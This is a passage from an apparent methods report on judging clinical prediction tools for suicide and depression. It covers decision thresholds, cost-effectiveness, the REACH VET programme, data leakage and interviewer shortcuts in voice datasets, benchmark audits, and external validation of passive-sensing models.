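For rare outcomes, the relevant thresholds on the curve can be very close to zero. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* predicts self-harm or suicide within 30 days among people prescribed treatment for opioid dependence, and plots thresholds from 0% to 0.6%. The model was better than screening everyone only at thresholds above 0.06%. At 0.15%, it identified 69% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. A threshold of 0.15% means accepting about 670 false alarms to find one more case, which might be reasonable if the follow-up is a short conversation at an appointment the patient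 is already attending.

### Is suicide prediction accurate enough to use?

Ross and colleagues worked out the PPVs given earlier for US primary care by simulating the lifetimes of a population of adults divided into 1,000 levels of suicide risk. Everyone the risk model flagged had an extra appointment and was offered either follow-up calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). They assumed, based on earlier trials, that the calls prevent 17% of suicide attempts and CBT prevents 53%. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year of life weighted by the person's health.

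| At 95% specificity | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity needed | 17% | 36% |
| 95% confidence interval | 7% to 37% | 23% to 60% |
| Sensitivity needed if the treatment works half as well | 34% | 74% |

The PPV they require is p, with money included among the harms. Net benefit is zero when the PPV equals p, so a tool with a lower PPV does worse than flagging no one. This explains why the PPV needed for the calls, 0.8% for attempts, hardly changed when they halved or doubled the population's risk. The sensitivity needed fell from 34% at half the risk to 8% at double the risk.

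Of every 750 people flagged at a PPV of 0.8%, about six would attempt suicide within a year, and the calls would prevent one of those attempts. The appointments and calls would cost about $130,000. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already treat people at similarly low risks. US guidelines recommend blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat once the yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

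Three published health-record models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at this specificity. All three are accurate enough for the calls, and the best is accurate enough for CBT.

Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), like Spittal and colleagues, judge such models too inaccurate to use. Their paper, *Pokorny's complaint*, traces the problem back to a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. Nielssen and colleagues want services to work out what adequate care is and try to give it to every patient. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide.

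The share of false positives doesn't show on its own whether a prediction tool is useful. If 96.3% of positive predictions were wrong, the PPV was 3.7%, far above the minimum Ross and colleagues require, though the patients and the length of follow-up differ. In decision-curve terms, the critics are recommending that services flag everyone, which is the best strategy when even the patients at lowest risk are above the threshold p. That may be true after self-harm. In primary care, the average yearly risk of an attempt is only about 0.17%, so the calls make economic sense only if something identifies the people at higher risk.

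The 17% and 53% used in the economic analysis come from trials that mostly involved people who had come to an emergency department, often after an attempt. When Ross and colleagues published, there was no evidence on whether the same help works for people who are identified by a model and had not sought help. If the calls worked half as well, only the best of the three models would be accurate enough to make them cost-effective. Under a stricter limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the calls would require a model with a sensitivity of 57%, which none of the three reached. The analysis also left out staff training, the cost of installing the model and harms such as stigma.

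Ross and colleagues conclude that the results justify pilot projects but not large-scale use, which seems right. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a similar modelling study from England, which found that using a tool called OxMIS with a 1% threshold on people with severe mental illness could save money and slightly improve health.

### Flagging a fixed share of people

Many suicide models flag a fixed percentage of people with the highest predicted risk, however high or low that risk is. Spittal and colleagues describe the top 5% as a common choice in research. With a percentile threshold, a service knows how many people it will have to follow up, which matters when staff are limited. But the threshold doesn't take into account whether everyone flagged is at high enough risk to benefit from follow-up, or whether people just below it would benefit too.

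REACH VET, a programme run by the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), sets its threshold as a fixed share of patients at each medical facility. Every month, staff run a model on patients' health records and list the 0.1% with the highest scores, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Clinicians then review those patients' care and contact them. At seven facilities in June 2021, the lists had between 16 and 46 names.

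In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated REACH VET scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the top 0.1% comprised 6,276 of about 6.28 million patients and included 3.4 of the 179 who died by suicide in the following 30 days. The PPV was therefore 0.054%, and the threshold missed 98% of the deaths. When they counted attempts as well as deaths, the PPV was 5.2% and the threshold missed 85.5%. They seem to have ranked all patients nationally, so these are not exactly the patients the programme flagged.

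A table from the Veterans Health Administration shows what other percentiles would catch. Multiplying the relative suicide rate in a group by the group's share of all patients gives the sensitivity. These are the figures for the first month:

| Share flagged | Patients flagged | Suicide rate compared with average | Sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 5,970 | 33.2 times | 3.3% |
| 1% | 59,697 | 9.5 times | 9.5% |
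| 5% | 298,484 | 4.1 times | 21% |
| 10% | 596,968 | 3.4 times | 34% |
| 50% | 2,984,831 | 1.5 times | 75% |

The 3.3% is higher than the 1.9% that Harris and colleagues found for 2018. Even if the table is right, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% would mean contacting about 54,000 more people a month to reach another 6% of those who die by suicide, or roughly 11 people.

Whether that is worth doing depends on p, but the VHA did not choose 0.1% on that basis. According to Harris and colleagues, the VHA focused on this group because its suicide rate was 30 times the average. That rate shows the group is at high risk, but not why the cutoff should be 0.1% rather than 0.3%.

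In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) linked the REACH VET programme to fewer recorded suicide attempts but not to fewer deaths. They also followed patients just below its threshold, ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3% for predicted risk. Within six months, 0.16% of these patients died by suicide, compared with 0.28% of those in the top 0.1%. Both rates are well above the 0.07% a year at which Ross and colleagues found follow-up calls cost-effective. The comparison is rough because REACH VET involves more than a few calls per patient, but it suggests that the threshold may be too strict.

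Ranking patients within each facility also means that two facilities with 30,000 patients each will both flag 30, even if one serves many more veterans in crisis. A patient at that facility could go unflagged with a score that would put them near the top of the other facility's list.

These figures are for the programme's original model, which used 61 variables. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that a new version came into use in June 2025. It uses 650 predictors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*.

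### Two thresholds with an uncertain band

Some tools have two thresholds. They flag people above the upper one, don't flag people below the lower one, and treat those in between as uncertain. This makes sense when the uncertain band has its own action. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* set two harm-based thresholds in advance for a model that predicts which patients will not respond to standard drugs. A risk above 50% would justify starting clozapine, which has rare but serious risks, and a risk above 10% would justify close monitoring.

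It is a problem if a tool gives no result to people in the band between the two thresholds and the developer leaves them out of the accuracy figures. Suppose the invented tool has a specificity of 50% at its lower threshold and 90% at its upper one.

| | Below both thresholds | Uncertain band | Above both thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Depressed | 17 | 46 | 37 |
| Not depressed | 450 | 360 | 90 |

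The band contains 406 of the 1,000 people and almost half of those with depression. The tool's accuracy depends heavily on how the developer counts them:

| People in the band | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out | 69% | 83% |
| Counted as not flagged | 37% | 90% |
| Counted as flagged | 83% | 50% |

If a single threshold were applied to everyone, a specificity of 83% would give a sensitivity of only 49%. Leaving out the people in the band raises the sensitivity to 69% without improving the tool, because those people are the hardest to classify. A wider band would make the figures look even better.

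A developer should therefore report how many people fall into the band, how many of them are cases and what happens to them. If they all get a questionnaire, the fair measure is the combined accuracy of the tool and questionnaire for everyone who started the screening. If nothing happens to them, they count as unflagged, and the middle row of the table applies.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

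Developers should fix the threshold before looking at the test results, whatever method they use to choose it. If they try many thresholds on the test data and report the best, some of the apparent accuracy will be due to luck.

Suppose a developer wants 90% sensitivity and has 10 cases in the test data. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest score among them flags nine of the 10, so the developer reports 90%. But on average, 2/11 of future cases from the same population will score below that threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected sensitivity in new people is therefore 82%, and it could easily be from 55% to 97%. With 100 cases, the same procedure gives an expected sensitivity of 89%, so the bias nearly disappears, but most sensor studies have much closer to 10 cases than to 100.

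The remedy is for the developer to choose the threshold using the development data, record it with the model version it belongs to, and apply it unchanged to people whose data played no part in the choice. The record should give the actual score rather than a label such as "the Youden threshold", because recalculating that threshold on the test data will produce a different score and reintroduce the bias. Percentiles have a similar problem, since the top 5% of the test sample may start at a different score from the top 5% of the development sample.

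Even a threshold fixed in this way can produce different error rates elsewhere. Suppose the invented tool, set at 90% specificity, is used in a clinic where patients are older and all score half a standard deviation higher because they are less active. The AUC is still 0.75 because every score shifts by the same amount, but specificity drops to 78% and sensitivity rises to 57%. False positives more than double, from 90 to 195 per 1,000 people, and at p = 20% the net benefit falls from 0.0147 to 0.0080.

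REACH VET's scores shift in this way in real health records. Harris and colleagues looked separately at about 49,000 veterans who had recently been in contact with the criminal justice system. The threshold that flagged 0.1% of all patients flagged 1.5% of this group. It caught 28% of their suicides and suicide attempts, compared with 14.5% among patients as a whole. It also wrongly flagged about 1.4% of those who had neither, about 15 times the overall rate.

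A clinic that adopts a tool can keep the original threshold and accept the new error rates, or it can reset the threshold using its own patients. Resetting may well be better, but the published sensitivity and specificity then no longer apply, and the clinic needs to measure them again in a new group of patients.

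## Looking for leakage and over-optimism in the development study

Choosing a threshold depends on reliable estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the published figures for wearables look too good. Liu and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 89% (95% confidence interval 83% to 93%) and a specificity of 93% (87% to 96%) for detecting depression, with an AUC of 0.96. Ten of their 16 studies used only movement data. The average difference in activity between depressed people and others is 0.71 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of only about 0.69. An AUC of 0.96 would require a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations. Using several features from the same wristband helps, but probably not that much.

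The results for predicting depressive episodes were weaker, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 65% across three datasets from two studies. A flag multiplies the odds of an episode by about 2.5, compared with 13 for detection. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to noisy data and patients with several conditions. The task is also harder, because the tool has to distinguish depressive episodes from other periods rather than patients from healthy volunteers.

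All of these figures come from internal validation, meaning that developers tested each model on data from the study in which they built it. Ten of the 16 studies seem to have been retrospective. Liu and colleagues count 11, but one of those is Mullick and colleagues' study of adolescents. Most of the retrospective studies reused Depresjon, the public dataset of wrist recordings from 55 people mentioned earlier.

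This reuse makes the evidence look larger than it is. The total of 1,189 patients includes the same 55 people nine times. The total of 13,593 "samples" mixes people with recordings, and one study contributes 4,125 samples from those 55 people. The Depresjon studies supply 88% of all the samples.

Two of these studies got very different results. *Comparison of Night, Day and 24 h Motor Activity Data for the Classification of Depressive Episodes* has the highest figures in the meta-analysis, with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% on 3,574 records. *Applying machine learning in motor activity time series of depressed bipolar and unipolar patients* always tested its models on a person left out of the training data. Liu and colleagues give its neural network a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 78%. The studies also prepared the data differently, so the testing method may not explain the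 whole gap, but a reviewer should check that method first.

### Leakage by person

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during development and inflates its measured accuracy. One form occurs when the training and test data contain different days or audio clips from the same person.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use an invented study of Parkinson's disease to illustrate the problem. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person provides ten recordings, always at the same speed. If the developer splits the recordings at random between training and test sets, the model can learn that anyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it classifies every test recording correctly. The model is right about half the time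 when the developer tests it on people who are not in the training data.

The model would still score 100% if someone shuffled the four diagnoses, because it would learn the new label for each speed. A reviewer can therefore ask the developer to shuffle the diagnoses between people and repeat the analysis. If accuracy stays high, the model is identifying individuals rather than detecting their illness.

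Saeb and colleagues also trained models to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone sensors. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2% even with two people. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with 30. They then reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearables and found that 28 (45%) had split by record. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in papers that split by person. This comparison is rough because the papers covered different conditions, but in a simulation, splitting by person gave an error much closer to the true one.

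A model can still use shortcuts when the data are split by person. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little points out that if all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can look accurate on new people from that study just by detecting age. He also argues that a person left out for testing may be unlike anyone in the training data, which can make the model look worse than it should. That objection is less convincing for screening, because a screening tool will often be used on people unlike those in its training data. For tools that track a known patient, Gaël Varoquaux recommends testing on later data from the same person.

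Leakage can greatly affect the results of voice tools. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews in American English in which a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more counts as depression. The researchers cut the interviews into clips and set aside 714 clips from 38 people as the test set. They then trained each model on two different sets of 5,117 clips, one with no clips from those 38 people and one that included 714 of their other clips.

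| Model, with its speech component retrained for the task | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, overlapping speakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wav2Vec with a simple classifier | 58.7% | 97.7% |
| Wav2Vec using all its layers | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| XLS-R with hand-designed voice features | 58.7% | 67.0% |

After training on overlapping speakers, the first model also correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking in 91% of clips, compared with 2.6% expected from guessing. The XLS-R model did so in only 5%, and it gained much less from the overlap. About 70% of the people in DAIC-WOZ were not depressed. If the test clips had the same mix, none of these models did better on new speakers than a tool that never flagged anyone.

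The matching clips in the overlapping set came from the same interview, so the models may have recognised the room or microphone as well as the voice. Yeh and colleagues describe this set as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, but at a real follow-up visit the recording would be new and the patient might have recovered.

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity Estimation*, assessed 66 papers that used DAIC-WOZ. At least six had leakage by person, and another 16 gave too little detail to tell. In their audio experiment, leakage cut the average error on the data used to monitor training from 5.0 to 3.6 points on the 24-point PHQ-8 scale. For people who appeared in neither the training nor the monitoring data, leakage raised the error from 5.0 to 5.4 points.

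A less obvious kind of leakage can occur when developers have few cases and create artificial ones by blending or altering real recordings. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* warns that if they do this before splitting the data, artificial cases made from a test person's recordings can end up in the training set.

### Models that learn from the interviewer

In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, a hidden person operates Ellie, an animated interviewer with 191 set prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained some models on Ellie's words alone and others on the participants' words alone. They compared the models by macro-F1, the usual score in this field. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one number, where 1 is perfect, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for the depressed group with the F1 for everyone else.

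On 35 evaluation interviews, one type of model scored 0.88 with Ellie's words and 0.85 with the participants' words. Another scored 0.84 and 0.72. Both did better with Ellie's words because of her follow-up questions. When participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, she asked how long ago and whether they still went to therapy. A model could identify many depressed people from these questions alone.

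Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found a similar shortcut in two other collections. In ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, a model given only the interviewer's words scored 0.98, while one given only the participants' words scored 0.79. The advantage was less consistent on separate test interviews. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the same type of model scored lower with the interviewer's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68).

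Danylenko and Unold found that 28 of their 66 papers included the interviewer's speech in the input. A model trained on that input may rely on the interviewer's questions and fail on an ordinary phone call, where nobody asks them. Wearable studies can have similar shortcuts. If some patients wear the device on a hospital ward and the healthy volunteers wear it at home, a model may learn to recognise ward routines instead of depression. Depresjon records which patients were inpatients, so developers who use it can check for this problem.

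### The audit of clinical-interview benchmarks

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, ran four tests, which they call probes, on the datasets behind much of this research. They cite a review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC-WOZ and related datasets. Their main dataset was E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ with 275 participants, 86 of them depressed. Most papers that use E-DAIC report results on the same official test set of 56 people.

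In Probe A, Ishikawa and Duke did not use that test set. They left out one participant at a time, trained on the others and predicted whether the person left out was depressed. They compared a model trained on transcripts, a general-purpose language model that estimated each person's PHQ-8 answers without training on E-DAIC, and a combination of the two.

| Input | Macro-F1 | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
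|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transcript model | 0.621 | 0.647 | 50% | 75% |
| Language model's estimate | 0.686 | 0.825 | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 63% | 82% |

Ishikawa and Duke believe the macro-F1 of 0.723 is the highest published result for this kind of test, and it is lower than many results on the official test set. A tool that never flagged anyone would score 0.41. The language model ranked people better on its own than in the combination. Its input also included the interviewer's questions. Ishikawa and Duke argue that it could not have learned the prompt shortcut because it was never trained on the labels, but a follow-up question about therapy would still give it a strong hint.

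In Probe B, Ishikawa and Duke examined whether the official test set can show which model is best. They built 96 models and ranked them twice, once on the 56 people in the test set and once by cross-validation on the other 219 people, which means repeatedly setting aside part of the data for testing and training on the rest. The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the best model on the test set came 41st in cross-validation. No model was in the top three of both rankings.

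They also redrew the 56 test people at random 4,000 times, allowing repeats, to see how much the ranking depended on who was in the test. The winner came first in only 32% of these draws, and its rank ranged from about 1st to 19th. A lead of a few points on this test set is therefore very weak evidence that a method is the best.

For Probe C, Ishikawa and Duke took two published systems with nearly perfect results and ran them unchanged on outside data. One used text from CMDC, a set of Chinese interviews, and had an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUC of 0.98 on its own data. The other combined audio and text from ANDROIDS and had a macro-F1 of 0.955. Both had kept each person's data on one side of the split, so leakage by person cannot explain their results on the outside data.

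| System | Outside data | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CMDC | MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| CMDC | PDCH (Chinese), middle cut-off | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| CMDC | E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| CMDC | ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |
| ANDROIDS | CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.400 | 0.630 |
| ANDROIDS | MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.425 |
| ANDROIDS | PDCH (Chinese) | 62 | 0.503 | 0.520 |
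| ANDROIDS | E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.524 |

The score of 0.238 on E-DAIC is exactly what a tool would get by flagging all 275 people. On PDCH, the CMDC system's scores at three cut-offs for depression (0.127, 0.361 and 0.446) are all consistent with flagging nobody. The system therefore seems to have flagged everyone in E-DAIC and nobody in PDCH at the same decision threshold.

Some of the failures are due to language. The ANDROIDS system uses an Italian language model for text, and its audio part alone did better than the full system on CMDC, with an AUC of 0.768. But the CMDC system also did badly on the two other Chinese datasets. Those datasets are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop in AUC from 0.98 to 0.44.

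Probe D tested whether the models respond to talk about symptoms. Another language model marked the parts of each E-DAIC interview in which the participant talked a lot about symptoms and the parts in which they hardly did. The text model's estimated probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher in the symptom-heavy parts. The audio model's estimate hardly changed (−0.004).

The text model could still be useful in a clinical interview, where what people say about their sleep or mood matters. But this result is poor evidence that the model could detect depression when someone is talking about football. The audio result is no more encouraging, since a model that detects nothing would also give flat scores.

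### Too many features and too many models

With few people and many features, some features will separate the groups by luck. The AUC of a useless feature averages 0.5, but it varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about:

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with and without depression. With 30 in each group, the standard deviation is 0.075. The table shows the AUC to expect from the best of several useless features, unrelated to each other, if the developer measures the AUC on the same people used to choose the feature.

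| Useless features tried | 30 people per group | 300 people per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

In a study of 60 people, the best of 100 useless features would therefore look slightly better than activity counts, which have a real association with depression. A combination of several such features would look even better, so PocketPPD's choice of features probably inflated its figures. Developers can avoid this by choosing features again in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data.

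Choosing among models has the same effect. Watawana and colleagues tried several versions of each model and kept the one that did best on the 35 DAIC-WOZ development interviews. Their best word-based model of participants' speech scored 0.85 on those interviews and 0.59 on the 47 test interviews. Part of the gap may exist because the two sets of interviews differ in difficulty, but anyone who saw only the 0.85 would badly overestimate the model's performance.

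Only 20 of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed reported results on a separate test set, and 54 relied on a single training run. Many models start from random values, so a second run can give a different result. Developers should fix the threshold in advance, and they should decide when to stop training and which model to keep without using the test labels. They should also report how many models they tried and give the results for all of them.

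### What the model adds to a simple baseline

An accuracy figure means little without a simple alternative to compare it with. For a yes-or-no tool, the alternative could be never flagging anyone, or a model that uses only age and sex. For a tool that tracks a patient, it could be the patient's own average, as in MONDY.

Danylenko and Unold compared their severity models with a baseline that predicted the average PHQ-8 score from the training data for everyone. The baseline had an average error of 5.15 points on the test set, and their audio model without leakage had an error of 5.00. They conclude that none of their models beat the baseline. The audio model did slightly better on the test set, but a difference of 0.15 points on a 24-point scale is too small to matter. Without the baseline, an error of 5 points could look respectable, because several published models do no better.

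The obvious baseline for predicting suicidal thoughts is what the person said the day before. In *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026) analysed daily surveys from 77 adolescents during the four weeks after they left psychiatric hospital, to predict passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without thoughts of killing oneself. They used only self-reports and hospital assessments, with no passive sensing. They tested each model on one adolescent at a time and tuned it only on the others.

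| Method | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Yesterday's answer to one question | 0.832 |
| Logistic regression with limits on its weights, 44 predictors | 0.901 |
| The same method, 53 predictors | 0.901 |
| Random forest, 44 predictors | 0.898 |
| Random forest, 53 predictors | 0.896 |

The previous day's answer alone accounted for most of the model's predictive performance. Adding nine predictors from the hospital stay, including depression, anxiety and past suicide attempts, did not improve the predictions, even in the first days at home. The more flexible random forest did no better than logistic regression.

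The increase from 0.83 to 0.90 could be useful, but it may not require 44 predictors. The two strongest predictors were how long the thoughts had lasted and how often they had occurred, both averaged over the past week. The survey did not measure duration on 82% of the days with passive ideation, so the researchers estimated it from frequency. A weekly average of the answers about frequency might therefore perform nearly as well as the full model, but they did not test that.

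The 95% confidence interval for the simpler 44-predictor model runs from 0.899 to 0.903, which is far too narrow for 77 people. Even if all 1,546 daily observations were independent, it would run from about 0.88 to 0.92. As in PocketPPD, part of the apparent accuracy may also come from identifying which adolescents are usually at risk, since some never reported a wish to be dead.

The developer of a passive sensing tool should have to show what the tool adds to the same few questions. If people are willing to answer them, a small gain may not justify months of tracking. If they are not, the developer needs evidence from people who don't answer, and a study that takes its labels from daily surveys can provide little of that.

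### Questions for any development study

A reviewer can find most of these faults by asking:

- How many different people are in the data, and how many of them are cases?
- Did every person's data, including any artificial copies, stay on one side of the split?
- Could the model tell the groups apart by age, device, hospital routine or the interviewer's questions?
- Did the developers choose the features, settings and threshold without using the test data?
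- How many models did they try, and how much do the results change from run to run?
- How much better is the tool than a simple baseline or a few direct questions?

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are sound. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes mellitus after gestational diabetes* describes its 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one, in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis.

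According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the analysis questions cover sample size, validation strategy, missing data, leakage and overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). The predictor questions include whether each input will be available when the tool is in use, which should identify a model that depends on Ellie's prompts. The analysis questions do not include a comparison with a simple baseline, so reviewers should ask for one separately. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a high risk of bias in any one area makes the overall rating high.

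*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what authors should report, including where the data came from, how they built the model and how they tested it. A paper that follows this guidance can still have leakage, but readers have a much better chance of noticing it. At present, readers often can't tell whether a study has leakage. Of the 66 papers in Danylenko and Unold's review, 61 left out at least one detail needed to reconstruct the experiment, and only ten had public code.

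Liu and colleagues applied PROBAST+AI to their 16 wearable studies. For model evaluation, they rated seven at high risk of bias, three as unclear and six at low risk. They still called the overall quality acceptable and pooled the high-risk studies with the rest. A separate result for the six low-risk studies would have been more useful than the headline 89% and 93%.

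## Validating the tool on new people, places and devices

Even a development study with none of the faults in that list may show only how well a tool works on people like its participants. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on people from a different place, time or study. This is much closer to real use, because a clinic will run the tool on patients, phones and watches that were not in the development study.

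### How to run the test

The developer first freezes the model's weights, the decision threshold and every step that prepares the data for the model. These steps include how the software estimates sleep and how many days of data it needs to work out what is usual for a person. If the developer changes any of these after seeing the results, the study counts as further development and the tool must be validated again.

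Researchers then recruit from the population named in the written claim. If the claim is about primary care patients, they invite patients in the order they attend, rather than recruiting depressed people from a psychiatric clinic and healthy people through an advertisement. The sample should include patients who have arthritis, work night shifts or have a new baby if the practice has them.

Every participant gets the reference-standard interview, and the interviewer must not know the tool's score. An interviewer who knows the tool flagged someone may ask more searching questions and find more symptoms, which would make the tool look better than it is. Interviewing only the flagged people would give the PPV but not the sensitivity, because nobody would find the cases the tool missed.

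Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, recommends reporting calibration, sensitivity and specificity at the threshold, and net benefit alongside the AUC. Suppose researchers test an unusually good invented tool on 2,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. It flags 80 of the 100, along with 190 of the other 1,900, and its predicted risks add up to 125 cases. The report would then look like this:

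| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| Specificity | 90% | 89% to 91% |
| PPV | 30% | 24% to 35% |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.029 | 0.021 to 0.038 |

The second row shows that the tool overestimates risk. A full report would add a calibration plot.

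### How many cases the test needs

Specificity has a narrow interval because 1,900 people contribute to it. Only the 100 true cases contribute to sensitivity, whose approximate 95% interval is:

Sensitivity ± 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of cases)

With 100 cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 8 points. The number of people to recruit is the number of cases needed divided by the prevalence.

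| True cases | 95% interval around 80% | People needed at 10% prevalence | At 5% | At 0.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 64% to 96% | 250 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 4,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

The last column shows why most of the evidence on suicide comes from health-record models. No sensor study in the reviews discussed so far included anywhere near 20,000 people.

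PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI, treats a validation with fewer than 100 cases as too small, though newer guidance has updated that rule. The cases should also be 100 different people. A hundred at-risk weeks from 20 mothers contain much less information, because weeks from the same mother resemble each other.

Researchers can do fewer interviews by interviewing everyone the tool flags and only a random sample of the rest, but this makes their estimate of missed cases much less precise. In the example, they could interview all 270 flagged people and one in five of the 1,730 others, which takes 616 interviews instead of 2,000. They would expect to find four of the 20 missed cases and would multiply the number they found by five to estimate the total. But they could easily find one or seven instead, so the estimated sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 94% because of sampling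 chance alone.

### How rarely anyone runs it

Shen and colleagues reviewed 42 passive sensing studies of clinically diagnosed disorders, published up to February 2025, and found external validation in one (2%). Because the review covered diagnosed disorders, it leaves out most research on students.

Suicide models built mainly on health records and other routine data are externally validated a little more often. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found 167 models, of which 14 (8%) had been externally validated. Those 14 had 29 validations in total, 26 of them using data from the United States. Only 28 of the 167 models were reported in enough detail for anyone else to calculate a patient's risk, so most could not be tested independently.

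The median AUC was 0.82 in the development studies and 0.81 in the external validations. Seyedsalehi and colleagues conclude that pessimism about predicting suicide is not based on evidence. The separate outcomes are less reassuring:

| Outcome | Median AUC in development | Median AUC in external validation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Non-fatal self-harm | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Either | 0.79 | 0.85 |

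The overall median stayed high because the combined outcome had the most validations and the best results. These are also mostly different models, and researchers may be more likely to validate the promising ones. Still, an AUC of 0.76 for suicide in new patients is well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Only nine of the 29 validations reported calibration, and only two of the 29 were at low risk of bias. Both tested OxMIS, a tool that review co-author Seena Fazel helped develop.

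### What happened to sensor tools in new groups

The most thorough tests of passive sensing come from the GLOBEM project. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and Fitbit data from students at one US university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. The four datasets cover 497 people, some of whom took part in more than one year. Students counted as cases if they scored as having at least mild symptoms on a short depression and anxiety questionnaire or a longer depression questionnaire. Between 40% and 47% of responses met that definition.

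The team rebuilt nine published methods for detecting depression and added nine from general machine learning, of which eight were existing methods for coping with changes in the data and one was their own. They trained each method on three of the years and tested it on the fourth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.50. Some methods had several versions, and all 25 versions scored between 0.498 and 0.547.

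| Method | Later weeks, same students | A year left out of training | Before and after the pandemic began | Same students, another year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best earlier method within one year | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| Chikersal and colleagues' method | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Reorder, the team's own method | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |

The first column is the easiest test, because the model was trained on earlier weeks of data from the same students. The method that did best on that test performed at chance level on data from a new year. A tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 54.7% each would have an LR+ of 1.2, so a flag would raise a person's chance of being a case from 10% to about 12%.

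Balanced accuracy can fall just because the threshold no longer suits the new group, even if the model still ranks people well. *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, makes that explanation unlikely because it also reported low AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The study combined data from two universities in 2018 and 2019, covering 534 students. When the researchers left out one of the four datasets at a time, the best AUC was 0.575, from Reorder, and the best earlier method reached 0.541.

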